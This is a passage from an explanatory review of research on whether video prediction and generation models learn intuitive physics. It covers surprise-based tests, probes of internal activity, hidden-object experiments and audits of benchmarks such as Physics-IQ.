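The GRASP results are what you would expect from a model that has learned about gravity and inertia, but the IntPhys results are the opposite. They are especially odd because V-JEPA's training randomly mirrors clips, so a left-right flip should be familiar to it.

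Even the GRASP result for the up-down flip has another possible explanation, because flipping a video also puts the floor at the top of the picture. Playing a video backwards doesn't change the individual frames, so the result for reversed videos is better evidence that V-JEPA has learned something about how events unfold. Hu and colleagues say their work is ongoing and plan to compare more models with people.

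Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, took a more direct approach. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

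Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not a platform was there to stop it. If surprise had followed the physics, it would have been higher when the ball fell through the platform or stopped in midair. Perhaps the model extended the fall from the opening frames. This is one type of event, but the result fits V-JEPA's earlier failures on solidity.

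Hristov and colleagues also fitted a fixed cut-off to identify impossible videos one at a time. It was 53.9% accurate on new scenes and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

Unusual motion doesn't fully explain V-JEPA 2's prediction error either. In a separate experiment with simulated clips from Physion++, a set of physics test videos, the researchers repeated a single frame so that nothing moved, and the error was usually higher than for the original clip. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error slightly. Prediction error seems to depend on several things, and physical impossibility is at most one of them.

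Measuring surprise only where the impossible event happens can reduce this mixing. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the frames and patches where each pair of videos differed physically, and compared the errors there with the errors over the whole picture. When a screen hides the change, measuring only the marked regions also excludes a switch in background noise that happened seconds earlier.

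The effect varied between models and principles. On the continuity tests in Physical Concepts, another set of simulated videos, the original V-JEPA rose from about 68% with the whole picture to 73% with only the marked areas. A version trained on children's head-camera video fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. All the models scored below 50% on whether objects keep moving in the same direction, however the researchers measured it.

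In one IntPhys pair, V-JEPA 2's error in the marked area was higher for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect this was because only the possible video had a moving object there. A moving object is harder to predict than an empty background, so an object that wrongly vanishes can make the video easier to predict.

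## What do video models represent about motion and hidden objects?

Researchers can read a lot of physical information from the internal activity of video models, including how fast a ball is moving and whether it is there. There is much less evidence that the models use this information to predict what comes next. In the most detailed test so far with hidden objects, V-JEPA 2 usually stopped predicting a moving ball about 0.3 seconds after it went out of sight.

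Most of the evidence comes from probes, which can show that information has reached part of a network but not that later parts use it. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it will also pick up anything that correlates with the labels. A probe trained on IntPhys, for example, could learn to detect the sudden change in background noise that is a flaw in the impossible videos.

### Motion, layer by layer

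V-JEPA 2's encoder passes a video through a stack of layers, each of which reworks the previous layer's output. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained a separate probe on each layer to sort IntPhys videos into possible and impossible. Probes on the early layers did little better than guessing. Accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The jump came at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels.

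These were the original IntPhys videos, so the probes may have been detecting the change in noise. The researchers also used simulated clips of a single ball, which avoid this problem because the probes had to estimate the ball's motion rather than spot an impossible event. Probes could estimate speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the model. Probes that detected shuffled frames improved at a similar depth, while probes that counted objects didn't show the same jump.

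The physics engine in a video game stores an object's direction once and uses it for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 does something similar. If the network used direction to judge whether an event was possible, probes for direction and probes for possibility should rely on similar patterns of activity. But the patterns were 69° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap, and random patterns would overlap about as much. The researchers concluded that the network uses separate representations for different tasks.

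The two tasks depended on some of the same parts of the network. In layers near the jump, some parts combine information mainly from nearby patches and moments. When the researchers suppressed this local processing over time, accuracy fell from 78% to 52% on IntPhys but only from 34% to 30% on classifying photographs. The readable signal therefore depends on local processing, but so might a signal based on a sudden change in noise.

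### Changing the activity

Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction of motion that V-JEPA 2 represented. Altering the activity along a single dimension had almost no effect, leaving the represented direction more than 80° from the target. Altering the activity along all of the several dozen dimensions they had found brought the direction within half a degree of the target. They measured the result with a probe, so the experiment shows how the network stores direction, but not whether its predictions would change too.

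*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports steering whether a small, 12-layer version of VideoMAE represents a video as possible. Alam trained a probe to detect impossible IntPhys videos, then pushed the network's activity in the direction that the probe associated with "impossible". This raised the probe's average probability that a video was impossible from about 0.6 to 1.0. Pushing the other way lowered it to nearly 0.

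This result is weaker than it sounds, because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the effect. Let f be the average activity at the probe's layer, w the probe's weights and b a constant. The probe's score is w·f + b. The steering vector is v = w/‖w‖, which is the list of weights scaled to length 1. Adding α times this vector gives

w·(f + αv) + b = (w·f + b) + α‖w‖

The score has to rise whenever α is positive, even if the probe has learned nothing about physics. Pushes at earlier layers also moved the score, so the change survives a few steps of processing. Pushes after the probe's layer had no effect because a later layer can't affect an earlier one, though Alam takes this as a sign that the physics is localized at the probe's layer. Alam didn't test whether VideoMAE's reconstructions changed. The probe was only 70% accurate, and a probe on the first layer did almost as well.

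### Different probes, different rankings

The results also depend on the kind of probe. A linear probe usually gets the network's activity averaged over the whole clip, which discards much of the information about what happened when. A temporal probe is a small network that gets the patches separately and can compare one moment with another. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, used both kinds on six models. These are four of them:

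| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys 2, linear probe | IntPhys 2, temporal probe | MVPBench, temporal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | A less noisy video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA | A summary of the missing parts | 48.4% | 64.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | A summary of the missing parts | 38.6% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | Missing pixels | 31.4% | 73.9% | 91.9% |

IntPhys 2 counts a scene as correct only if both possible videos score as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six if the scores were random. On MVPBench, the probe has to get both videos in a pair right.

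Changing the probe reverses the order of these four models on IntPhys 2. The temporal results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for V-JEPA 2. So the study doesn't support a simple ranking of training methods, and Punzo and colleagues don't claim one.

V-JEPA 2 did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2 when researchers measured its prediction errors, but the probes of its internal activity did far better than chance. Perhaps that activity contains information that the prediction errors don't reflect. The probes also had an advantage, because researchers trained them on labelled IntPhys 2 videos.

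### Do video generators know more than they show?

A video generator normally starts from noise, so it has no internal activity for a video that already exists. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* therefore runs the generator's steps backwards, from the finished video to the noise, and records the activity along the way. Linear probes on this activity in the generator WAN averaged 81% across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for one size of V-JEPA 2.

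Video generators work on a compressed version of the video, which separate software produces. Probes on this compressed version scored only 50%, so the researchers concluded that the generator builds the physical signal itself. They also found that probes could recover a thrown ball's starting position and speed almost perfectly.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a similar gap for the strength of gravity in simulated videos. It measures fit with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on a single compressed frame scored 0.07 to 0.12, while probes on the generator's activity for that frame scored 0.41 to 0.81. A single frame contains little information about acceleration, so the generator must be combining information across frames.

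But a linear probe may miss information that is there. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) took WAN's compressed versions of the IntPhys videos and calculated how much each region changed from frame to frame, ignoring whether values went up or down. With this one fixed calculation, linear probes picked the right video in 78% of pairs, up from near chance. Whatever clue they used was already in the compressed video before the generator processed it, though the generator may make such information easier to read.

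Testing the claim that generators "know more than they show" also requires comparing their internal activity with the estimate of the finished result that it yields at every step. Ghorbani made this comparison in generators of human movement, which output joint positions, so that balance and falling can be calculated exactly. One-fifth of the way through generation, the estimate predicted the final motion's balance slightly better than the activity did when both had equally flexible and well-tuned probes (R² of 0.89 versus 0.86), and adding the activity to the estimate did not improve the prediction. Linear probes alone would have suggested hidden knowledge, because with them the activity predicted balance better than the estimate did (0.84 versus 0.72).

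The main exception was how fast a jumping body would fall, where the activity raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 early on. The advantage faded as the estimate improved. Ghorbani didn't run this comparison on a video generator, so *The Invisible Hand of Physics* could still be right about video generators.

That paper also tests which layers matter for generation by adding noise to one layer at a time and using probes to judge the resulting video. In WAN, adding noise to layers near the start did the most damage, although probes read physical plausibility best around the 22nd of 30 layers. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to which layers matter most for generation. The researchers describe their results overall as correlational.

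### Hiding a ball from V-JEPA 2

It is easier to test whether V-JEPA 2 uses the information it represents, because it has a predictor designed to fill in what is hidden from the encoder. Garrido and colleagues had measured only the size of the prediction errors in their tests of the original V-JEPA. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) examined what V-JEPA 2's predictor fills in where a hidden object should be.

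They began with films of magic tricks, in which an object vanishes from a closed hand, for example. V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of movement and didn't rise at the moments that people found surprising. Since this could mean either that the model had no expectation or that the measure couldn't detect it, they designed a more direct test:

1. They made simulated videos of a ball moving in a straight line. At a certain moment, the ball either carries on or vanishes. The two versions are identical except along the ball's path after that moment.
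2. They removed the patches along the path from that moment on, so the encoder got no information about which version it was.
3. The predictor filled in summaries for the missing patches.
4. The encoder processed each complete version, giving one set of summaries with the ball present and one with it absent.
5. The researchers checked which of the two the predictor's version was closer to at the ball's expected position.

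They repeated this in 60 scenes, with balls of different sizes and various distracting objects, and recorded the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to "present". As a control, they ran the same test on scenes where they had never drawn a ball. These are the results for V-JEPA 2 in size H:

| Time since the ball was last visible | Moving ball | Control | Stationary ball | Control |
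|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.27 s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 0.53 s | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 1.07 s | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The moving ball disappears from nearly all the predictions by the second time step, equally quickly in the smaller model (L) and the larger one (g). The stationary ball lasts longer, but copying the last visible patches would have predicted that it was present about 97% of the time.

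The fall from 0.92 to 0.00 exaggerates how suddenly the prediction itself changes. The researchers also calculated how much closer it was to one version than to the other:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the predicted summary, and z_present and z_absent are the encoder's summaries of the two versions. A perfect prediction would give 1 for the ball and −1 for the empty background. The average fell from +0.014 to −0.030, a small shift that happened to cross 0 in almost every scene.

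So the prediction retains some information about the ball. On a scale where 0 is the version without the ball and 1 is the version with it, the prediction was 0.43 after half a second and still 0.33 after nearly three seconds. When there was no ball, it was about 0.14. Xie and Alanwar say that "lost" refers to the choice between the two versions, not to the information about the ball.

### Filling in from the neighbours

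One possible reason for the loss is that V-JEPA 2 can often fill in a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same instant, so a gap with background on every side is likely to be background too. When the ball reappeared at the end of the clip, the model still didn't connect its appearances before and after the gap, and only the prediction right next to its reappearance changed, from 0.00 to 0.15.

The main test also differs from V-JEPA 2's training, which hides blocks for the whole clip and covers about 90% of the picture. In a version closer to training, the researchers hid a block in every frame, kept the ball in view for 2.1 seconds as it approached the block, and hid a random 90% of the rest of the picture. Size H then kept predicting the ball for 1.1 seconds, with shares between 0.87 and 1.00. It seems to have used the ball's earlier movement, since there was little left to copy from at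 the same instant. Sizes L and g still stopped predicting the ball within 0.3 seconds.

### Readable but not used

In another version of the test, a box closes over the ball and either stays put or moves away with the ball inside. When the box opened half a second later, size H predicted the ball in 5% of scenes. Yet a probe on the encoder could tell from the closed box's patches whether there was a ball inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy, for the full 3.5 seconds tested. (The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames where the ball goes in, so this isn't the same as remembering.)

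The researchers then applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output at the moment the box opened. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after a half-second delay and in none after longer delays. But a new probe trained on the predictor's output could almost perfectly distinguish scenes with a ball from those without. The output therefore contained information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball that is there.

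In videos of real hands, the encoder itself lost most of the information about a coin when a hand closed over it. Probes detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but 56% to 59% once the hand had closed.

Cosmos, Nvidia's generative model, gave evidence of expecting the ball after about two seconds in 87% of scenes where the box stayed still, but in only 23% of scenes where the box had moved. VideoMAE kept almost no information about the ball, even without a box.

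### Training the expectation

V-JEPA 2's difficulty doesn't seem to be inherent to latent prediction. When Xie and Alanwar continued training the size L model on ordinary video with blocks hidden throughout each clip, it learned to keep predicting a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but still not a stationary one. When they added masks that appeared partway through the clip, the model kept predicting stationary objects but tended to predict that moving ones stayed where they were last visible.

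They could also teach it about containers. They trained only size H's predictor, for 3,000 steps, on simulated scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. During training they hid the inside of the opened box, so the predictor had to predict what was there. Afterwards, it predicted the ball in every test scene where the box held one, even after 2.9 seconds. It predicted a ball in at most 2% of the control scenes, where the box was empty.

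Its score on IntPhys rose too, from 84.2% to 93.3%. To check whether learning about hidden objects had improved its intuitive physics, the researchers trained other copies on similar scenes but without the special masks over the opened box. In one version objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in the third every object jumped to a random position in every frame.

| Extra training for size H | IntPhys, fixed context | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
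|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 1.00 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 | 0.00–0.30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 | 0.00–0.30 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 | 0.00–0.30 |

The first score always gives the model two frames of context, while the second uses the lowest surprise across several context lengths. Training on normal movement without the special masks raised the first score as much as container training did, although the model still didn't predict a ball in a closed box. Even training on scenes where no object stayed put gave about half the gain, perhaps because the model was adapting to simulated video. Whether motionless scenes are better training than random jumps depends on which score is used.

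A higher IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned object permanence, even when its training was designed to teach that. A model can also score poorly on IntPhys after learning to keep track of a hidden object. The researchers trained both the encoder and the predictor on videos of real hands closing over coins, which had been added to the footage. The models could usually tell whether a coin should be in the reopened hand, though the main tests used only 12 new events. On IntPhys, with two frames of context, they scored 27% and 31%, well below chance.

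These comparisons used the original IntPhys videos, so some of the gains could also come from the flaw in the background noise. Container training did not improve IntPhys 2 scores, which stayed between about 51% and 54%.

The hidden-ball test also has weaknesses. The model trained on randomly jumping objects predicted a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes, although no object in its training data stayed still. In these simple scenes, the test can't show whether a model has learned that objects persist or only copies what was last visible. Container training used the same kind of simulated scenes as the test, so the perfect score is less impressive, but the model still scored 0.85 to 0.97 with backgrounds from real video. The container-trained model also kept predicting a ball for a while even when the end of the clip showed that the ball had gone.

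Xie and Alanwar limit their main finding to simulated scenes and to the released V-JEPA 2 models. They didn't test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot's actions, and they haven't yet tried the two-version test on real video of objects going out of sight. They would also like to run the test on a model with a built-in memory for objects, to see how high a model scores when it definitely has one.

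## How closely do generated videos follow real physics?

Researchers can film a real event, give a video generator the beginning, and compare what it generates with the rest of the film. On the main test of this kind, a generator scores 100% if its video matches the film as well as a second recording of the same experiment does. In September 2026, the highest published scores were between 40% and 50%. But some of the shortfall has causes other than bad physics, such as a camera that moves when it shouldn't, or an opening image that leaves several outcomes possible.

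### Filming every experiment twice

Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced this test, Physics-IQ, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets. They ran each experiment twice and recorded both runs with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 videos.

Each video lasts eight seconds, and the model has to generate the last five from the first three. Many models accept only one image, so they get the last frame of the first three seconds instead. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, and that frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. A good continuation would show the dominoes falling as far as the duck and the rest staying up. Most models also get a written description of the scene, which isn't supposed to give away the outcome.

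Because the cameras don't move, software can find motion by marking the pixels whose brightness changes. It then calculates the overlap between the real and generated videos, which is the number of pixels marked in both divided by the number marked in either. Physics-IQ uses three versions of this overlap and one measure of error:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | Where anything moved at any point in the video |
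| Spatiotemporal overlap | Where things moved in each frame |
| Weighted spatial overlap | Where things moved, and for how much of the time |
| Pixel error | The value of every pixel, whether or not anything moved there |

If a generated ball follows the right path but moves too slowly, the video scores well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The third measure can distinguish a pendulum, which keeps crossing the same area, from a ball that rolls through it once.

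Two real recordings of the same experiment don't match perfectly, because a splash or a tumbling block never repeats exactly. The two takes had an average spatial overlap of 0.68, or 0.54 when timing also counted. No model could be expected to predict these chance differences, so Motamed and colleagues used the match between the two takes as the upper limit for model scores.

### The first scores

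In early 2025, VideoPoet did best of eight model versions, scoring 29.5% when it got the opening clip and 20.3% when it got one image. OpenAI's original Sora came last, with 10.0%. Sora's score partly reflects its frequent cuts to a different shot, even though the prompt asked for a fixed camera.

People's judgments mostly agreed with the scores. Participants saw a real video and a generated one from each of 25 experiments, and they picked the generated one as more physically plausible at most twice for any model. They also preferred the higher-scoring model in three of four comparisons between models.

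Motamed and colleagues also tested whether realistic-looking videos were more physically accurate. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. Gemini was right 56% of the time for Sora's videos, barely better than guessing, and 75% to 87% of the time for the other models' videos. Sora's videos looked the most realistic by this measure, but Sora had the lowest physics score. Runway Gen 3 produced a photorealistic video in which someone lowers a burning match into water and a lit candle appears from nowhere.

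Across the eight versions, the correlation between realism and physics score was −0.46 and not statistically significant (p = 0.249). Eight data points are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, which is how the researchers describe them. Leaving out Sora changes the correlation to about +0.2. The safer conclusion is that a model can produce realistic-looking videos without getting the physics right.

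### What the audit changed

By 2026, developers were using Physics-IQ to compare and improve their models, so flaws in the test mattered more. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the test's 198 reference videos and found unclear prompts for 69 and irrelevant motion in 59. These counts include 20 videos with both problems, so 108 videos needed some correction. Two of the test's creators advised on the audit.

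Some prompts left out information that a person would need to predict the outcome. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck without giving its speed, and a model generated a ball that stopped before reaching the duck. The researchers rewrote the prompt to state that the ball hits the duck. This gives away part of the outcome, but the model still has to predict what happens to the duck. They also described the fixed camera more clearly and added that nothing else happens in the scene. With the old prompt for a motionless duck on a table, one model had generated a hand that reached in and touched the duck.

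The irrelevant motion came from things like the mechanical grabbers that release objects at the start of an experiment. A grabber can change more pixels than the falling object does, so a model could lose points for failing to predict the grabber's movement. Rädsch and colleagues removed such motion by freezing that part of the picture, or by freezing the whole picture once the experiment was over.

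They also replaced the scoring formula. The old one averaged each overlap across all experiments before dividing by the average ceiling. Suppose two takes of a splash overlap by 0.3 and the average ceiling is 0.6. A generated splash as good as the second take would get only half marks, while an experiment with a ceiling of 0.9 could earn one and a half times full marks. Pixel error also had little effect on the old score. Sora had by far the largest error in the first study but lost only about 3 points for it.

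The new formula scores each video separately:

s = ¼ [ min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃) + min(1, r₄/v₄) ]

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the generated video's three overlaps with the first take, and v₄ is its pixel error. The r values are the same measurements for the second take. The last fraction is the other way up because a lower error is better. With invented numbers, the calculation for one video might look like this:

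| Measure | Generated video | Second take | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Weighted spatial overlap | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Pixel error | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

The four ratios average 0.4, so the video scores 40%. A model's overall score is the average over all 198 videos.

Rädsch and colleagues tested six models on both versions, giving each model one image:

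| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9% | 34.8% | 2nd to 1st |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7% | 33.4% | 3rd to 2nd |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4% | 32.2% | 1st to 3rd |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7% | 29.1% | 5th to 4th |
| Sora 2 | 12.7% | 26.5% | 6th to 5th |
| P-Video | 22.5% | 25.3% | 4th to 6th |

Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 stayed in the same order. The new formula alone didn't change the ranking. The improved prompts helped Sora 2 most, roughly doubling its score on the original test, largely because it moved the camera less. Wan 2.2 was the only model that did worse with them. It also lost the most when the researchers removed irrelevant motion, which suggests that some of its lead came from motion unrelated to the experiments.

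The audit found an even larger change in Sora 2 over time. In a single run in October 2025, with the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8%. By December it scored 13.5%, and in April 2026 it averaged 12.7%. A commercial model's score may therefore not apply to the version available a few months later. Pixel error also rose sharply over the same period, but this could be because the camera had started to move, so Sora 2 hadn't necessarily become worse at predicting how objects behave.

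### Scores in autumn 2026

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists scores from the public leaderboard for the corrected test as of 23 September 2026, and adds some of its own measurements. These are some of the main results:

| Model | From one image | From the opening clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8% | 37.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3% | 46.5% |
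| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8% | – |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4% | – |
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 32.2% | – |
| Magi-1 | 30.2% | 48.4% |
| Sora 2 | 26.5% | – |

The paper's researchers measured the opening-clip scores for Cosmos and MiniMax themselves. The other scores are published ones.

The two columns measure different things because three seconds of video show how fast a ball in midair is moving and in which direction, which a photograph can't. Magi-1 scores 18 points higher with the clip, so it seems to make good use of this information. MiniMax H3 scores slightly lower with the clip, perhaps because it handles video input less well.

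Prompts also matter. Cosmos 3 Nano scored 37.3% when a language model, Claude Opus 5, rewrote the prompts in the format Nvidia recommends, and 30.2% in the researchers' runs without this format. Some of the difference could come from other settings, or from Claude's ability to predict what would happen in the scene.

The paper's method raised Cosmos 3 Nano's scores to 43.6% when it started from one image and 49.5% when it started from the clip. The researchers gave the generator extra slots to hold a forecast of the coming frames, which a V-JEPA model makes from the opening. During training, they adjusted the generator so that these slots matched V-JEPA's summary of what really happened. The paper also reports scores of 51.2% and 55.1%, but for a model trained on the centre camera's videos of the same 66 experiments and tested on the left and right cameras' views. Its training videos therefore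 included the outcome of every experiment in the test.

### Measuring objects and asking questions

Physics-IQ needs a real recording of every scene. Other tests check the generated video itself for physical mistakes, so they can use any scene that someone can describe.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses specialized vision software to measure the objects in generated videos. One program finds an object's outline, others estimate its distance from the camera and track points on its surface, and formulas check whether the results are consistent. For example, an object that hides another should be closer to the camera. The test has 600 prompts and 25 physical measures, 17 of which come from calculation alone. A vision-language model judges things that are harder to measure, such as melting, and helps with a few other measures.

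These are the October 2026 scores for videos generated from an image:

| Model | Following instructions | Visual quality | Motion and persistence | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 96.8 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 29.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 92.8 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 20.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.6 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 23.6 |
| Wan 2.1 | 84.6 | 59.2 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| LingBot-Video | 80.2 | 58.1 | 60.7 | 26.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 19.5 |

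Mechanics covers stability, forces, momentum and energy. Every model did much worse on mechanics than on following instructions, and the models that followed instructions best weren't consistently better at mechanics. MiniMax H3 beats Wan 2.2 on the corrected Physics-IQ but trails it on mechanics here, so the choice of test affects which model looks more physically accurate.

The scores are out of 100, but Chen and colleagues chose by hand the thresholds that turn measurements into marks, so a score of 20 doesn't mean a fifth of the videos obey the laws of mechanics. Some measures also barely distinguish between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, all 12 sets of results (six models, each working from text and from images) fell between 1.00 and 1.19 for rotation and between 2.90 and 3.10 for speed and acceleration. Marks this similar may reflect the measuring software more than the videos.

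To validate the measures, the researchers had ten people rate each of 375 videos. The rank correlation between people's ratings and the automatic scores was 0.77 overall, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.83 for conservation of energy but only 0.24 for continuous motion and 0.13 for object permanence. Each of these three correlations is based on only 15 videos, and the one for object permanence is indistinguishable from zero. LingBot-Video's high score for object permanence, 4.7 out of 5 against 3.1 to 3.4 for the other models, is therefore weak evidence that it keeps better track of objects.

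A simpler approach is to give a vision-language model a list of questions about each video. PhyGenBench, one of the tests in *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026), checks whether the expected phenomenon appears, whether events happen in the right order and whether the result looks natural. For a video of an ice cube in a hot pan, the questions might be "Does the ice melt?" and "Does water appear before steam?"

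Such questions are easy to adapt to new scenes, but the answers can be too favorable. When Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model score the same physical properties that their software measured, the model gave the top mark 74% of the time. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.14, compared with 0.84 for the software's measurements.

Another test, WorldModelBench, checks each video against five physical laws. Cosmos 3 Nano scores 4.5 out of 5 on it, but only 30.2% on the corrected Physics-IQ with ordinary prompts. These scores can both be accurate, because a video can avoid obvious violations and still show the wrong outcome. A video in which little happens also has few chances to break a law.

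None of these tests measures object permanence or solidity well. In Physics-IQ, a ball that stays behind a screen changes no pixels, so the test can detect its disappearance only if the ball should have come out again. Motamed and colleagues saw objects pass through each other in generated videos but didn't report how often. The clearest evidence about hidden objects is still Xie and Alanwar's experiment, in which Cosmos usually predicted a ball in a box that had stayed still but not in one that had moved.

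### Keeping the best of several videos

A video generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different video each time. Developers can generate several videos and have another model choose the most plausible one. This raises the score without any change to the generator. The following results use the original Physics-IQ formula, with V-JEPA 2 as the judge. They come from the leaderboard on Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* page and from *Cosmos 3* (2026):

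| Model and input | One video | Chosen by V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Magi-1, one image | 30.2% | 36.9% |
| Magi-1, opening clip | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Cosmos 3 Super, one image | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Super, opening clip | 59.7% | 63.4% |

*GEOPHYS* also uses its measures of models' internal geometry to choose among candidates. *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) reports gains of about 5 points from choosing among only four candidates.

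The size of the gain depends on both the generator and the judge. Suppose a generator shows a ball bouncing correctly in 20% of its videos. The chance that at least one of ten videos is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With this same generator, a perfect judge would therefore pick a correct video about 89% of the time, while a judge that chose at random would do so 20% of the time.

The gains show that generators can produce videos closer to reality than their typical output, but not that a generator can identify which of its videos those are. They also don't show that V-JEPA 2 recognizes physical mistakes, since a judge that simply gave higher scores to videos with a steady camera would also raise the score.

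*World Models Need a Physical Registry* tried to choose the best video using information inside the generator. The researchers started ten videos and, partway through, measured how far the forecast in each video's extra slots had moved from V-JEPA's original forecast. They kept the video whose forecast had moved furthest. With an older Cosmos model, they could choose after 10 of the 35 noise-removal steps and finish only that video, which took 125 steps (10 × 10 + 25) instead of 350. The score from one image was 38.4%, compared with 37.7% when V-JEPA 2 judged the finished videos.

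The generator's internal activity therefore contained information that helped identify better videos. But much of that information may have come from V-JEPA. When the researchers blanked out V-JEPA's forecast in Cosmos 3 Nano, its score from one image fell from 36.0% to 16.8%. It's also unclear why moving away from the forecast should indicate good physics, although the rule worked in their tests.

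### When more than one outcome is possible

Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that Physics-IQ can penalize a video that is physically plausible but differs from the recording. Filming each experiment twice only partly solves this problem, because the second take allows for chance differences between runs but not for information the model never received. For example, the ball leaves the pipe at about the same speed in both takes, but a model that gets only one image has to guess that speed.

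Imagine an image of a ball rolling towards a heavy block. In the real video, the ball rolls 50 centimetres, hits the block and stops. One generated ball passes straight through the block and rolls on for a total of a metre. Another heads slightly to one side, misses the block and also rolls a metre, sharing only the first 10 centimetres of the real path. If all three paths are equally wide, the spatial overlaps are:

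- Through the block: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Past the block: 10 / (50 + 100 − 10) = 0.07

The impossible video scores much higher, even though the path in the second video is consistent with the image. If the model had received an opening clip showing the ball heading straight for the block, the second video would also be wrong. This is a good reason to trust scores based on opening clips more than scores based on a single image.

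A video that shows an impossible outcome can even have a lower average pixel error than a realistic one. Suppose a white ball is balanced on a ridge and is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left-hand path will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right. A generator with the correct probabilities sends the ball each way half the time, so it will disagree with the recording half the time, and its average squared error at that pixel will be 0.5. A generator that always makes the pixel grey (0.5), showing a blurred half-ball that could never exist, has a squared error of only 0.25.

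*What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) notes that some generators score higher on physics tests when they use fewer noise-removal steps. Their range of videos may be closer to the real range of outcomes, or the videos may simply be less varied. Comparing one generated video per scene with one recording can't show which is true.

A mismatch with the real footage is better evidence of bad physics when the opening leaves little doubt about what comes next and the two real takes agree closely, as you would expect for the dominoes and the duck. Generating many videos of the same scene also helps. If a model made twenty videos of the ball and the block, some balls could reasonably miss the block and others hit it. But if every ball that reached the block went through it, an unlucky guess about the ball's direction couldn't explain the failure.

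## Do models learn general laws or reuse familiar examples?

A video generator that continues a ball's path accurately may have learned a rule that holds for any ball, or it may have adapted the ending of a similar training video. Imagine two programs that each continue a video of a ball rolling at a steady speed. One applies the rule that the ball keeps its speed. The other stores videos of balls at speeds from 1.0 to 4.0, in steps of 0.5, and copies the one with the nearest speed.

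| Speed of the ball | Predicted by the rule | Predicted by the store |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

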